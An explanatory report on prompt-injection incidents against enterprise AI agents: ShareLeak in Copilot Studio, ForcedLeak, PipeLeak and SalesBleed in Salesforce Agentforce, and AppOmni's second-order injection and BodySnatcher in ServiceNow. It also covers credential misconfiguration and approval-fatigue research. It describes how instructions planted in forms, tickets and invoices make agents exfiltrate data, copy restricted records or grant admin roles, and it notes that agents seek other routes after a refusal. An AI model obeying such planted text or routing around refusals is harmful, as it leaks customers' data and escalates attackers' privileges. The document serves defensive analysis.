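Copilot Studio customers can connect an outside security product that receives the details of each proposed tool call and approves or blocks it before it runs. Such a check could have stopped the email if the customer had connected one and it had judged the request correctly.

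Some accounts also reported the researchers' test as a real theft. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with AI-generated text, states that attackers exploited the two flaws "in practice (not just theoretical)". This contradicts ShareLeak's CVE record, in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" on 24 January 2026. CISA made that assessment after Microsoft had deployed its fix but before the public disclosure. It also judged that an attacker could automate the attack, so the absence of known victims is not evidence that the attack was difficult.

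### Three leaks through Salesforce lead forms

In sales software, a lead is a record of a possible customer. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature lets a company put a form on its website and saves each entry as a lead directly in the company's customer relationship management (CRM) system, the database of customers, contacts and deals. An Agentforce agent that helps the sales team therefore reads text from strangers as part of its normal work.

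Noma Security had shown the danger in September 2025 with ForcedLeak. Noma planted instructions in the description field of a Web-to-Lead form and got the Agentforce agent to send CRM data to a domain related to Salesforce (The Hacker News, 2025). The domain's registration had expired, so an attacker could have taken it over, but it was still on Salesforce's allowlist, the list of addresses its software may contact. The flaw had a severity score of 9.4, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, and affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead turned on.

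The planted text could sit unnoticed in the CRM until an employee asked the agent about that lead. BeyondMachines therefore advised companies to search their existing leads for suspicious entries as well as apply Salesforce's protections, which close a route out of the system but don't remove instructions already stored there.

In response, Salesforce secured the expired domain again and, from 8 September 2025, enforced Trusted URLs, a control that stops Agentforce from sending output to web addresses outside the allowlist. This deterministic control worked even when an injection had succeeded, and it covered more than the one domain Noma had used. But it applied only to web addresses. The agent still read strangers' text alongside its instructions, had the same access to the CRM, and could still send email.

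In PipeLeak, the attacker needed no account and planted instructions in a public lead form. When an employee later asked the agent to review the lead, the agent followed the instructions, looked up other leads and emailed them out. The employee saw no sign that data had left. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, told VentureBeat that the tests hit no limit on how much data the agent would send and that it "would just continue to leak all the CRM". One form entry could thus expose every record the agent could access.

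Salesforce acknowledged the injection but at first called the exfiltration method "configuration-specific" and pointed to an optional setting that requires a person to confirm the agent's actions. After VentureBeat published its article, a Salesforce spokesperson said the company had "remediated the specific scenario described". According to Claw Times, the spokesperson added that human confirmation was now on by default for email actions.

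Salesforce's new default may not cover every agent. Adversa AI's *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks* describes custom actions that can send email without confirmation unless the operator turns confirmation on for each one. Both accounts can be true if the default applies to Salesforce's own email actions but not to custom ones. A customer would have to check every action to know whether it requires confirmation.

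In September 2026, Zenity Labs disclosed a third leak, SalesBleed, which bypassed the Trusted URLs control. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that it again began with a Web-to-Lead entry and that the data left through the domain name system (DNS). A computer uses DNS to look up a website's numeric address before contacting the site. The lookup can pass the site's name to a server run by the domain's owner, so the name can carry data even if no page loads. Zenity's test extracted company names and deal sizes, but the agent's query tool could also reach accounts and contacts.

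| Case | Disclosed by | How data left | What Salesforce changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | Noma Security, September 2025 | Request to an expired domain on the allowlist | Secured the domain and enforced Trusted URLs from 8 September 2025 |
| PipeLeak | Capsule Security, April 2026 | Email sent by the agent | Reportedly made human confirmation the default for email actions, April 2026 |
| SalesBleed | Zenity Labs, September 2026 | DNS lookup | Closed the gap in Trusted URLs on 18 August 2026 |

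The ForcedLeak fix did not prevent the two later leaks. It didn't cover email, which PipeLeak used. SalesBleed exploited a gap in how the fix handled web addresses, which Salesforce had intended it to control. In all three cases the agent accepted instructions from a lead form, but Salesforce's announced changes addressed how data could leave.

### Product defect or customer's configuration

Microsoft had already assigned a CVE to EchoLeak, but that flaw was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a finished assistant whose design Microsoft controls. With a platform such as Copilot Studio or Agentforce, the customer decides what an agent reads and which tools it has. The dispute is about how much responsibility the customer takes on by making those decisions.

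Capsule argues that the product is at fault, partly because Copilot Studio itself combined a stranger's form entry with the agent's instructions in the ShareLeak test. Customers who connect a form to an agent do not write the software that assembles the context. They might also reasonably have trusted the platform to deal with this danger, since Microsoft was advertising "strong built-in protections against agent manipulation" in Copilot Studio in September 2025, two months before Capsule found the flaw.

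Capsule also objects to insecure defaults. Reading new leads and sending email are ordinary tasks for a sales agent, and Web-to-Lead is a standard feature. If combining them lets a stranger extract the customer database, the vendor is better placed to make the combination safe than thousands of administrators are, because the vendor knows how the platform works and can change a default for everyone at once.

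Salesforce can point to choices that only the customer makes. Its *Best Practices for Building Secure Agentforce Service Agents* makes administrators responsible for understanding what data an agent uses and for defining its topics and actions. Customers can also set their own rules for which prompts the software allows or blocks. An agent with no email tool could not have leaked data the way PipeLeak did, and one restricted to the lead under review would have had little to leak. Salesforce cannot make these decisions alone because it does not know whether a company needs its agent to search every lead or email outsiders.

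Another, more general objection to using CVEs here is that a patch leaves the model's underlying weakness in place, so a CVE marked as fixed could give customers false confidence that their agents are safe from planted instructions. VentureBeat accepts that patching has this limit, but warns that if vendors treat such cases as configuration issues, customers' security chiefs will "carry the risk alone".

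The two companies' sharpest disagreement was over human confirmation. Salesforce offered it as the remedy, and Paz replied, "If the human should approve every single operation, it's not really an agent." This overstates what Salesforce had proposed, at least for PipeLeak. An agent that needed approval to send emails could still read, sort and update leads by itself. Paz's objection is stronger for an agent that mainly answers enquiries, since a person would have to approve most of what it does, and stronger still for agents like the one in ShareLeak, which start work with no employee present. A separate problem, which also arises in the next cases, is that people may not notice a bad request when they are asked to approve it.

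Both sides had commercial reasons for their positions. Capsule sells software that checks an agent's tool calls, and it launched publicly with $7 million in funding on the day it disclosed the flaws. Salesforce had an interest in not having the problem called a "vulnerability." Salesforce later changed the default, which is more informative than either side's argument. If it could make email actions safer for all its customers, at least part of the fault lay in the product, even though customers could have turned on confirmation earlier.

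That is a reasonable way to decide when to assign a CVE. A specific path from a public form to an outside inbox qualifies if the platform permits it by default and the vendor can close it. The general susceptibility of language models to planted instructions does not qualify, because no vendor can declare it fixed. By this test, PipeLeak deserved a CVE as much as ShareLeak did. If a customer had instead given an agent unnecessary access against the vendor's advice, that would be a configuration problem, and a CVE would not help anyone else.

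The ShareLeak record also shows how little information a CVE can give its readers. It refers to the exposure of sensitive information in Copilot Studio but does not mention forms, SharePoint Lists, email or planted instructions. Microsoft classified the flaw as command injection, a category for software that fails to neutralise special characters in a command. Planted instructions are written in ordinary language and don't need to contain such characters.

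Customers who read the record in January could not tell which agents to investigate, and Capsule's explanation came almost three months later. VentureBeat then advised companies to look for signs of theft between 24 November, when Capsule found the flaw, and 15 January, when Microsoft fixed it. Even that period may be too short, since the flaw must have existed before Capsule found it. Microsoft had already repaired its own servers, so the record would have helped customers most by including the details they needed to search their logs: which agents were exposed, from what date, and what a suspicious email looked like.

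## Copilot Studio agents that run with their maker's access rights

A shared Copilot Studio agent that runs on its maker's credentials can give an employee confidential data even if nobody attacks it or plants instructions in what it reads. In a February 2026 post on common configuration mistakes, Microsoft writes that every user of such an agent "inherits the maker's permissions". Administrators can prevent this with a setting, but it also stops agents that run with no user present.

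### How a junior employee gets a restricted file

Suppose a finance manager builds an agent to answer questions about expenses and budget codes. Most staff cannot open the finance department's SharePoint site, so she connects the agent to it with her own account and shares the agent with the whole company. The site also holds next year's draft budget, which lists planned job cuts and is restricted to five people.

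A junior employee in the warehouse asks the agent whether his department's budget will change next year. The model lists the files in the finance folder and requests the draft budget. Copilot Studio passes the request to SharePoint with the manager's stored sign-in. SharePoint confirms that the manager may read the file and returns it. The agent then tells the employee that the warehouse will lose six jobs.

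The employee signed in under his own name and asked an honest question. Microsoft's *Use Power Platform connectors as tools* tells makers who plan to give an agent their own credentials to first put it on a channel where users sign in. But signing in only controls who can talk to the agent. The agent queries SharePoint with the maker's credentials and doesn't identify the employee, which makes it a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

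In the notation of Siu and colleagues, let *A*(*s*) be everything that *s* may access under *R*, and let *T* be everything the agent's tools are able to request. With end-user credentials, Copilot Studio's name for delegated access, the employee can reach only the part of *T* that he may access himself. With maker credentials he also gains

$$T \cap \bigl(A(\text{manager}) \setminus A(\text{employee})\bigr)$$

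The manager could have made *T* smaller. Copilot Studio lets the maker fix a tool's inputs in advance or leave the model to choose them at run time. If she had set the file input to the expenses policy, the agent could not have requested the draft budget. She could also have connected the tool with an account that can open only the policy. Telling the agent never to discuss job cuts would have been much weaker, because the agent could still open the budget, and keeping its contents private would depend on the model obeying the instruction every time.

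The excess access can include changing data as well as reading it. Microsoft offers related SharePoint tools in groups, and the group for files includes a tool that creates files. A maker who adds the whole group so that an agent can read documents also lets the agent's users create files in the maker's name.

### Why makers choose their own credentials

Pentyala (2025) demonstrates a reasonable use, in which an agent shows the user a registration form and saves the entry in Dataverse, Microsoft's database for business applications, through the maker's connection. Users can register without having access to the database themselves. The risk is low if the tool can only create that one kind of record.

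Other makers want to share data that their colleagues cannot reach. Duffy (2026), in *How can I publish a CoPilot from Studio*, describes an agent connected to a company's ServiceNow system. The agent asked each member of Duffy's team for a ServiceNow sign-in, which they did not have. Duffy had read-only access, considered that sufficient, and solved the problem by switching the tool to maker credentials. Read-only access prevented the team from changing records through the agent, but Copilot Studio still let one maker decide who could see the company's ServiceNow data.

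Makers may also change the setting just to get an agent working. *Copilot studio agent keeps asking you to connect to an MCP server* (2025), a post on the programming blog It Ain't Boring, describes a test agent that kept asking for a connection that already existed. Switching from end-user to maker credentials stopped the requests, although the author did not know what had caused them.

Copilot Studio warns makers when they publish such an agent, in a notice that Pentyala quotes: "Anyone you share with can use the original author's credentials to access information". The warning is clear, but it goes to the person who has just chosen the setting, often for a good reason. In the finance example, the four other people with access to the draft budget would not see it. The manager would, but she might not think of the draft, because she built the agent to answer questions about expenses.

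### When a stranger's text reaches the same agent

If the finance agent also reads suppliers' invoices, an attacker could plant instructions in one of them to find the draft budget and send it out. An agent using end-user credentials could open the draft only if the question came from one of the five people allowed to see it. With maker credentials, it could do so when anyone in the company asked a question. The attacker would no longer have to reach a senior employee's assistant, which removes the limit on damage that Microsoft relies on in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

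Sharing the agent widely also gives the attacker more attempts. Imagine that the instructions work once in every hundred readings, and that staff questions lead the agent to read the invoice 200 times in a month. If the readings are independent, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

If the five people with access account for four of those readings, the chance of exposing the draft falls to 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 0.04, with end-user credentials. These figures are invented, and real readings are not independent, because a filter that catches a text once will probably catch it again. The example still shows why the number of users matters even when none of them is malicious.

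The attacker still needs a way to get the file out, such as the email tools in ShareLeak and PipeLeak. But no employee has to prompt the agent if it has an event trigger, which starts it when something happens in another system, such as the arrival of an email or a new SharePoint item. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* explains that the trigger sends the agent a message, called a payload, which contains information about the event and can include the maker's instructions for handling it. If the event is an email from outside, the payload can contain both the sender's text and the maker's instructions. The agent then acts with the maker's credentials, as the agent in ShareLeak acted with stored access when someone filled in a form.

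### Which tools use maker credentials by default

The type of tool determines whether Copilot Studio uses the maker's or the end user's credentials by default. Microsoft's February 2026 post appears to contradict itself on this point. It calls maker authentication "the default setting of certain tools", but then says that Copilot Studio configures tools to use end-user credentials by default.

Microsoft lists end-user credentials as the default for connectors and Power Automate flows (automated sequences of steps), and warns makers who change it. Microsoft's *Use Power Platform connectors (preview) in Copilot Studio* described the same default when the feature was still in preview.

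The computer use tool, which lets an agent operate a Windows machine by clicking and typing, is an exception because Microsoft lists maker-provided credentials as its default. Microsoft warns that anyone using a shared agent with this setting can act with the maker's access on that machine. The tool also posts screenshots of its work in the chat, so users may see whatever the maker's account has on the screen. Microsoft recommends the tool mainly for background work, where no user is available to sign in, which probably explains the default.

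According to Microsoft, computer use entered public preview on 27 May 2025 and became generally available on 7 May 2026. The documented default dates from the preview period, as does the February post. Microsoft may have changed the default when the tool left preview.

| Part of the agent | Default credentials | Can the maker change them? |
|---|---|---|
| Connectors and Power Automate flows | End user's | Yes, after a warning |
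| Computer use (preview version) | Maker's | Yes, if each user has an account on the machine |
| Event triggers | Maker's | No |
| MCP servers | End user's, in It Ain't Boring's test of November 2025 | Yes |

Microsoft's statement that both kinds of credentials are enabled by default refers to the administrator setting that controls which kinds makers can choose. It does not mean that a new tool starts with maker credentials.

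Duffy's experience suggests that the behaviour of some agents changed in late 2025. A few weeks before the post of 5 January 2026, Copilot Studio had warned that publishing would use the maker's credentials. By January, the agent prompted each user to sign in. Microsoft had already documented end-user credentials as the connector default, so the product may have changed in stages, or Duffy's own configuration may have changed.

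*Inside Copilot Studio*, from BeyondTrust, a company that sells software for controlling privileged accounts, reports that Copilot Studio "often" selects maker credentials when someone sets up a tool. In TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*, BeyondTrust researcher Simon Maxwell-Stewart says without qualification that Copilot Studio defaults to the creator's credentials for a tool's connection. "Often" could be accurate for a mix of tools that includes computer use. The unqualified claim conflicts with Microsoft's documentation for ordinary connectors, and BeyondTrust does not say which tools it tested or when.

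BeyondTrust's researchers used reverse engineering, sign-in logs and records of which permissions Microsoft's applications already hold. The logs and records helped them work out how connector requests travel through Microsoft's servers, but that route has little bearing on the choice of default. They do not count the tools or agents that use maker credentials. Maxwell-Stewart says that most organisations grant agents more permissions than they realise, but he also gives no figures.

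Security MEA's *BeyondTrust Data Shows 466.7% Growth in Enterprise AI Agents* covers a separate BeyondTrust analysis, which IT Brief New Zealand traces to the company's own product, Identity Security Insights. The figure measures growth in the number of agents, not how many run on their makers' credentials. The "real-world breach scenario" that Security MEA mentions, in which Copilot Studio agents leaked secrets and gave access to cloud infrastructure, was a demonstration by BeyondTrust's researchers.

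BeyondTrust's explanation of the danger is more reliable than its account of the default. The company describes an agent that answers questions in Slack about tickets in Jira, a system for tracking work. If the agent uses its maker's Jira account and everyone in Slack can reach it, guest subcontractors can read tickets that they could not open in Jira. This is true whether Copilot Studio uses the maker's account by default or the maker selected that option.

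### The setting that removes maker credentials

An administrator can take the choice away from makers with a setting called "Control maker credential options". The administrator can allow end-user credentials, maker credentials or both. The setting applies to an environment (a container for some of a company's agents, applications and data) or to a group of environments.

If the administrator allows only end-user credentials, the change applies to existing agents as well as new ones. Microsoft says it may take about a minute to spread. After that, new conversations use the user's own sign-in for any connected service, and the agent asks the user to sign in if necessary. The rule covers connectors, built-in actions and Power Automate flows, and it also blocks stored API keys, which are passwords that programs use. In the finance example, SharePoint would check the warehouse employee's permissions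 and not return the draft.

Microsoft (2025) announced the setting in May 2025, and the public preview began on 3 September. A Microsoft notice reproduced by the IT firm itelio listed general availability for 30 October 2025, but a later one gave the date as 25 August 2026. The setting is off unless an administrator turns it on, which supports Maxwell-Stewart's complaint that the controls most companies need are opt-in.

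It also has drawbacks for agents that people use directly. Duffy's colleagues would need ServiceNow accounts before the agent could help them. Microsoft lists user sign-in for tools as supported in Teams, SharePoint and custom websites, but not in mobile apps or channels that use the Azure Bot Service. Agents on unsupported channels could lose their tools.

The setting most disrupts agents that run on a schedule or in the background. Every tool call now requires a live user to sign in, so these agents fail for lack of credentials. If the finance manager had another agent that compared invoices with purchase orders each night, it would stop working even though no colleague ever talks to it. Because the setting applies to whole environments, a company can restrict those that hold shared agents and put background agents in a separate one, where someone reviews each stored sign-in.

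Microsoft's *Enforce safe sharing by detecting credential oversharing* (2026) describes another, narrower control, which prevents makers from sharing agents that rely on unsafe identities, including maker credentials. A notice on itelio gives 24 July 2026 as the start of its public preview, and Microsoft planned general availability for September. The control would catch the shared finance agent but could miss the nightly invoice agent, and a stranger can reach an agent without anyone sharing it. If an incoming email triggers the invoice agent, the sender can influence it even though the manager is its only authorised user.

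### What agents should use when no user is present

A background agent needs some stored access rights, but not necessarily all of an employee's. In *Secure Authentication for Autonomous Agents in Copilot Studio*, Reshmee says that such agents need maker-provided credentials and compares them to service accounts, the accounts companies create for programs. Reshmee recommends limiting them to well-defined, non-sensitive operations. A maker could do this by connecting the tools with an account created for the task. The nightly agent's account might read invoices and purchase orders but have no access to the draft budget.

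Copilot Studio would still treat that account as maker-provided, so the company would have to leave maker credentials enabled in the agent's environment. Someone would also have to manage the account's password and remove the account when the company retired the agent.

Another option is to let each user authorise background work in advance. Ferreira's *Configure triggers with end user credentials for seamless event driven automation* reproduces a Microsoft notice about a feature in which each person who receives an agent configures and enables it to act on their behalf when an event occurs. Dynamics Communities' *Power Platform 2026 Release Wave 1* also lists the feature, but according to Microsoft's trigger documentation, triggers can still use only the maker's credentials. If the feature works as described, colleagues would no longer use the maker's rights, but planted instructions could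 still make the agent act with the rights of each person who had enabled it.

Microsoft's longer-term answer is to give each agent its own identity. Its *Secured and Governed your AI Agents* (2026) announced a preview that does this for Dataverse. An administrator registers the agent as a user of the database and assigns it a security role written for its task. In Microsoft's example, a sales agent can read and update eligible leads, create activities and record outreach results, but cannot open unrelated tables or sensitive fields.

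This suits the invoice agent, because the administrator can write a role for its one job without copying anyone's rights. It suits a shared assistant less well, because the role does not change with the person asking, although a smaller role does limit how much the assistant can disclose. Microsoft advises developers to use an application's own identity only for shared operations that are not specific to a user, such as posting a system status or running a back-office job.

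### What a separate identity leaves unsolved

Collab365's *Copilot Studio agents now receive Entra identities* reports that, as of July 2026, new agents automatically receive an ID in Entra, Microsoft's directory of accounts. Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* explains that the permissions attached to this ID describe which connectors the agent may call, but not which files or mailboxes it may open. Makers still set up connections as before, so an agent can have its own ID while its SharePoint tool runs on the finance manager's sign-in.

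The ID still lets administrators see an agent's connectors in Entra and set conditions for their use, such as a particular network location. But Copilot Studio enforces these conditions only when the agent runs in Teams. Nobody in the customer's company, including its administrators, can generate access tokens with the ID. Custom connectors and MCP servers add no permissions to the ID, so an administrator who reviews only the Entra listing will miss these tools.

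The listing can also make an agent's access look more precise than it is. If a maker adds individual connector actions, the ID receives permission for those actions alone, but adding the whole connector lets the agent call every operation in it.

Microsoft tells customers that they cannot convert an existing Copilot Studio agent to the new kind of identity. They have to build a replacement, set up its channels and connections again, and retire the old agent. Elsewhere, Microsoft promises to migrate existing agents automatically at some future date. A company with hundreds of agents may reasonably wait for that, but until then its older agents, which are likely to include forgotten ones, stay outside the new controls.

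Even an agent with a carefully limited role can follow a stranger's instructions. Microsoft's sales agent reads leads and emails prospects, so an attack like PipeLeak could work using only the access its role allows. The role would block access to payroll tables, and the audit log would show which agent read the leads. The log alone would not identify the form submission that caused the agent to read them, so an investigator would also need a record of what the agent had in its context.

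## ServiceNow agents that call on other agents

ServiceNow's Now Assist agents can pass work to one another. If one agent cannot finish a task, the platform looks for another that can, and the user may never learn that a second agent took part. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni showed that a user with limited privileges could exploit this by planting instructions in a support ticket. An administrator's agents then disclosed the contents of another ticket that the attacker was not allowed to read. ServiceNow replied that the agents had behaved as intended.

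Two months later, AppOmni disclosed BodySnatcher, a flaw that let an outsider impersonate a ServiceNow user and command the platform's agents without planting any instructions. In May 2026, ServiceNow combined Now Assist with two other products as ServiceNow Otto, the name its newer documentation uses for the same agents.

### How one agent finds another

Employees can reach Now Assist agents through Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's chatbot. Suppose an engineer asks the chatbot to sort a fault report and open a task for the cabling team, but the agent that sorts reports has no tool for creating tasks. The AiA ReAct Engine, a component that moves information between agents and assigns them work, then needs a second agent. Another component, the Orchestrator, searches for the most suitable one. Nobody has to link the two agents in a fixed workflow beforehand.

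AppOmni found that this feature, called agent discovery, depends on three conditions, which ServiceNow's defaults all met:

- The language model must support discovery. Both models that customers could select at the time did.
- The agents must belong to the same team. ServiceNow automatically groups agents that a customer deploys to the same chat assistant, often without the customer realising it.
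- Each agent must be marked "discoverable". ServiceNow applies this setting when someone publishes the agent.

It is hard to tell from the last setting's name that it affects other agents. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Virtual Agent Designer*, from May 2025, defines a discoverable agent as one that the platform invokes when it matches something a user says. An administrator who read that definition would probably think about which staff requests could start the agent, not which other agents could call on it.

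Discovery also makes it harder to judge an agent by its own tools. Let *A*(*s*) again be everything that user *s* may access, and let *T*ⱼ be everything that agent *j*'s tools can request. An agent *i* working alone for *s* can reach *A*(*s*) ∩ *T*ᵢ. If *D* is the set of discoverable agents on its team, including itself, it can indirectly reach

$$A(s) \cap \bigcup_{j \in D} T_j$$

Adding one powerful agent to a team therefore expands what every other agent on the team can do, including those a reviewer had already approved as harmless.

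### AppOmni's experiment

AppOmni calls its attack "second-order prompt injection", a form of indirect prompt injection. Planted instructions redirect an agent with modest abilities, which then uses the abilities of other agents, so the agent that reads the instructions does not need the tools to carry them out.

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of security research, deployed several agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. The attack used two of ServiceNow's built-in agents. One categorised IT incidents and could read and summarise tickets. The other, the Record Management agent, could read, create and update records in any table derived from ServiceNow's task table.

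Costello also created a low-privileged user who could submit tickets but not read other people's. As this user, he submitted a ticket whose description contained instructions aimed at the contents of another ticket, which ServiceNow's access control lists prevented the user from opening directly.

When the administrator ran the categorising agent on the new ticket, the agent read the description and followed the planted instructions. The platform brought in the Record Management agent, and the restricted ticket's contents ended up in the new ticket. The low-privileged user owned the new ticket, so he could open it and read them.

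The stolen data never left ServiceNow, so controls on links, images and outgoing email, which were central to the Copilot and Agentforce cases, would not have stopped the theft. In other tests, Costello sent data out by email and got an agent to give a user the administrator role. The experiment shows that the attack can work, but AppOmni doesn't report how often it succeeded.

ServiceNow's prompt injection protection, part of a product called Now Assist Guardian, was on throughout. According to ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection*, in July 2025 it detected and logged attempts, and blocking them was optional. AppOmni does not say whether it had turned blocking on. The detector may have missed the planted text, or it may have logged an attack and let the agent continue, as Microsoft's safeguards reportedly did in the ShareLeak test.

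By March 2026, ServiceNow had made blocking the default for most of its AI skills. Administrators have to configure it for platform skills and skills that customers build. A separate property controls whether Guardian checks calls to MCP tools, and ServiceNow lists it as off by default.

### The administrator's rights in the attacker's service

The agents ran under delegated access, which ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* gives as the default, and did nothing that the administrator could not have done. In the notation of Siu and colleagues:

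$$(s_{\text{admin}}, s_{\text{restricted}}) \in R \qquad (s_{\text{author}}, s_{\text{restricted}}) \notin R \qquad (s_{\text{author}}, s_{\text{new}}) \in R$$

The administrator could read the restricted ticket and edit the new one. The new ticket's author could read his own ticket. Each of these permissions is reasonable, but together they let text move from a ticket the author could not open into one he could. Neither the access control lists here nor Graph's check in EchoLeak verified who would be able to read the result.

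EchoLeak's attacker was an outsider who had to get data out of the company. The ServiceNow attacker had an account and needed only a place inside the system that the administrator's agents could also access. Ticketing systems have many such places because people who report problems normally need to see the staff's replies.

Restricting the agents to administrators did not help, because the attacker never had to invoke them. The restriction also meant that whoever did invoke them would have extensive rights.

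The test involving the administrator role had a more lasting effect. An administrator may assign roles, so the agent again stayed within the rights of its user. But the new role changed *R*. The attacker could then have opened restricted tickets directly, and the access control lists would have allowed it.

### Why ServiceNow did not call it a flaw

ServiceNow's security team told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and ServiceNow updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. The Hacker News and CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* report no change to the defaults. Costello agreed that the behaviour was expected and found it alarming for that reason, since the settings are "easy to overlook".

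Capsule's objection to insecure defaults in Agentforce also applies to ServiceNow. A customer who accepted the defaults got the automatic grouping and the discoverable setting without choosing either, and both agents in the experiment came from ServiceNow. ServiceNow can still reasonably argue that the feature is meant to let agents cooperate. The agents stayed within the administrator's permissions, and customers could separate them or require approval for their actions.

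The whole attack may not have worked by default. According to AppOmni, such attacks succeed only when the agents' tools can run without approval. In AppOmni's later BodySnatcher demonstration, the Record Management agent's tool for creating records did require approval. The earlier experiment shows that discovery was on by default, but a customer may have had to change a tool's settings before an agent could alter a ticket without approval. That makes ServiceNow's position stronger than Salesforce's was over PipeLeak.

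Customers had little independent evidence for judging the risk. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents hosted at MIT, found no published safety evaluations or third-party tests for ServiceNow's agents. It lists AppOmni's work as risk research rather than an incident.

### Separate teams and narrow duties

AppOmni mainly recommends supervising powerful tools, dividing agents into separate teams and monitoring what the agents do. ServiceNow has since added a way to limit the roles an agent inherits.

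| Setting | Default | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Agents on the same chat assistant share one | A team for each task |
| Discoverable | On when someone publishes the agent | Off for powerful agents that others don't need |
| Override that makes every tool autonomous | Off | Leave it off |
| Roles inherited from the invoking user | All, unless the customer limits them | Only those the agent needs |
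| Injection detection | Block and log for most skills, by March 2026 | The same for platform and custom skills |

Putting the agents on separate teams would have stopped AppOmni's attack when the platform searched for another agent to help, because the Orchestrator considers only discoverable agents on the same team. The planted text could still have misled the categorising agent, but that agent could not have copied anything into a ticket. This deterministic limit needs maintenance, however, because ServiceNow automatically groups new agents deployed to the same assistant.

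An administrator can also turn off agent discovery in Virtual Agent completely. The chatbot then answers questions without using any agents, so few companies that have paid for them will want this.

Separate teams offer less protection when a task requires both reading and writing. An agent that resolves tickets has to read text written by strangers and then update records, so it may have all the tools an attacker needs. Narrower tools can help. The Record Management agent could change records across a family of tables, whereas a tool that can only set the current ticket's category from a fixed list could not be used to copy in text from another ticket.

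Chen, a ServiceNow employee, describes role masking, which ServiceNow released in December 2025. An agent's builder lists the roles it may use, and the agent ignores the invoking user's other roles. If an administrator invokes an agent that only sorts tickets, masking can prevent the agent from using the administrator's power to assign roles. According to ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents*, the feature works only if a system property is set to true. Without role masking, agents inherit all the user's roles, which ServiceNow says may increase the risk of privilege escalation.

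Masking would probably have been better at blocking the grant of the administrator role than at preventing the ticket from being copied. To copy the ticket, AppOmni's attack needed only a role that can read and edit tickets, which an agent that manages tickets legitimately needs. Chen explains that a mask on a workflow carries over to its agents and their skills. Customers should test whether it also carries over to an agent that the Orchestrator finds. If it doesn't, a tightly limited agent could pass work to one with broader roles.

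Preventing the copying would require a rule about where data may go, as in mandatory access control, which a later section explains. Monitoring can reveal it afterwards. AppOmni suggests comparing the original request with the tools the agents used, and sells software that does this. An agent asked to categorise a ticket, for example, has no obvious reason to edit its description. ServiceNow's own kill switch for runaway agents would miss a single copied ticket because it looks for repeated activity across at least 25 records. By default, it only issues a warning.

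### What human approval can and cannot catch

Each Now Assist tool can run in autonomous or supervised mode. In supervised mode, the agent asks the user for approval before using the tool. AppOmni recommends supervised mode for tools that change records or send email, and Chen recommends it for sensitive or critical actions.

In AppOmni's experiment, supervised mode would have shown the administrator a request to edit a ticket that he or she had only wanted to categorise. Approval takes place outside the model, so an instruction in planted text is not enough to skip it. But the protection depends on the administrator noticing the unexpected edit and refusing it.

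Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how often people notice dangerous commands, though they concern Claude Code, a programming tool. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the tool's permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore arranged a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command.

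Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An administrator approving changes to a hundred tickets a day would reach 50 prompts by midday. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this decline "approval fatigue", meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The human testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked just under 90%. The testers were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and a person who saw only a few prompts might well be more careful than they were. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default.

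People did considerably better in a different experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who approved each action separately let through 40.3% of the excessive ones. They saw far fewer prompts than many of Anthropic's testers, and the prompts described everyday consequences such as spending money or deleting something. Either difference, or the tasks themselves, could explain the better result.

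Yan also let some participants set rules in advance for each kind of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. Participants in this group had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Supervised mode also postpones the decision, so a company that already knows an agent should never assign roles would do better to remove that ability.

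Even a reviewer who isn't tired can miss a problem, because the prompt may leave out the facts that matter. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. In the ServiceNow case, an edit to a ticket might look routine unless the prompt also showed that the new text came from a restricted ticket and that the edited ticket's author could read it.

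*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of trouble with agents that work on files. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of them, and 31 involved prompts that did not explain what the command would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that agents often look for another route after a user refuses permission, so a single refusal may not end an attack.

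*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks that deliberately wear reviewers down or give them harmless-looking summaries to approve.

None of these studies tested ServiceNow's prompts, but together they are a good reason to use supervised mode sparingly. Most help desks assign roles or email people outside the company rarely enough that an administrator can consider each request properly. Routine ticket updates are too frequent for that and are better handled by tools that can change only the ticket and fields in question.

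### BodySnatcher

Supervised mode also depends on the platform correctly identifying the person who gives approval. The BodySnatcher vulnerability (CVE-2025-12420) let an attacker with no ServiceNow account impersonate any user whose email address they knew, without that user's password or a second proof of identity. The attacker could then direct agents with that user's rights.

The fault lay in connections that let outside chatbots and agents exchange messages with ServiceNow. According to AppOmni, these connections accepted an email address as sufficient proof of a user's identity and used the same secret credential for every customer, so anyone who obtained the credential could contact any company that had the connections active.

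The agent received an instruction that appeared to come from an administrator and carried it out with an administrator's rights, as delegated access requires. ServiceNow had identified the attacker as that administrator before the model read anything, so even a model that could perfectly separate its user's words from everyone else's would have followed the instruction. This was not context contamination, because no untrusted document changed what the agent did.

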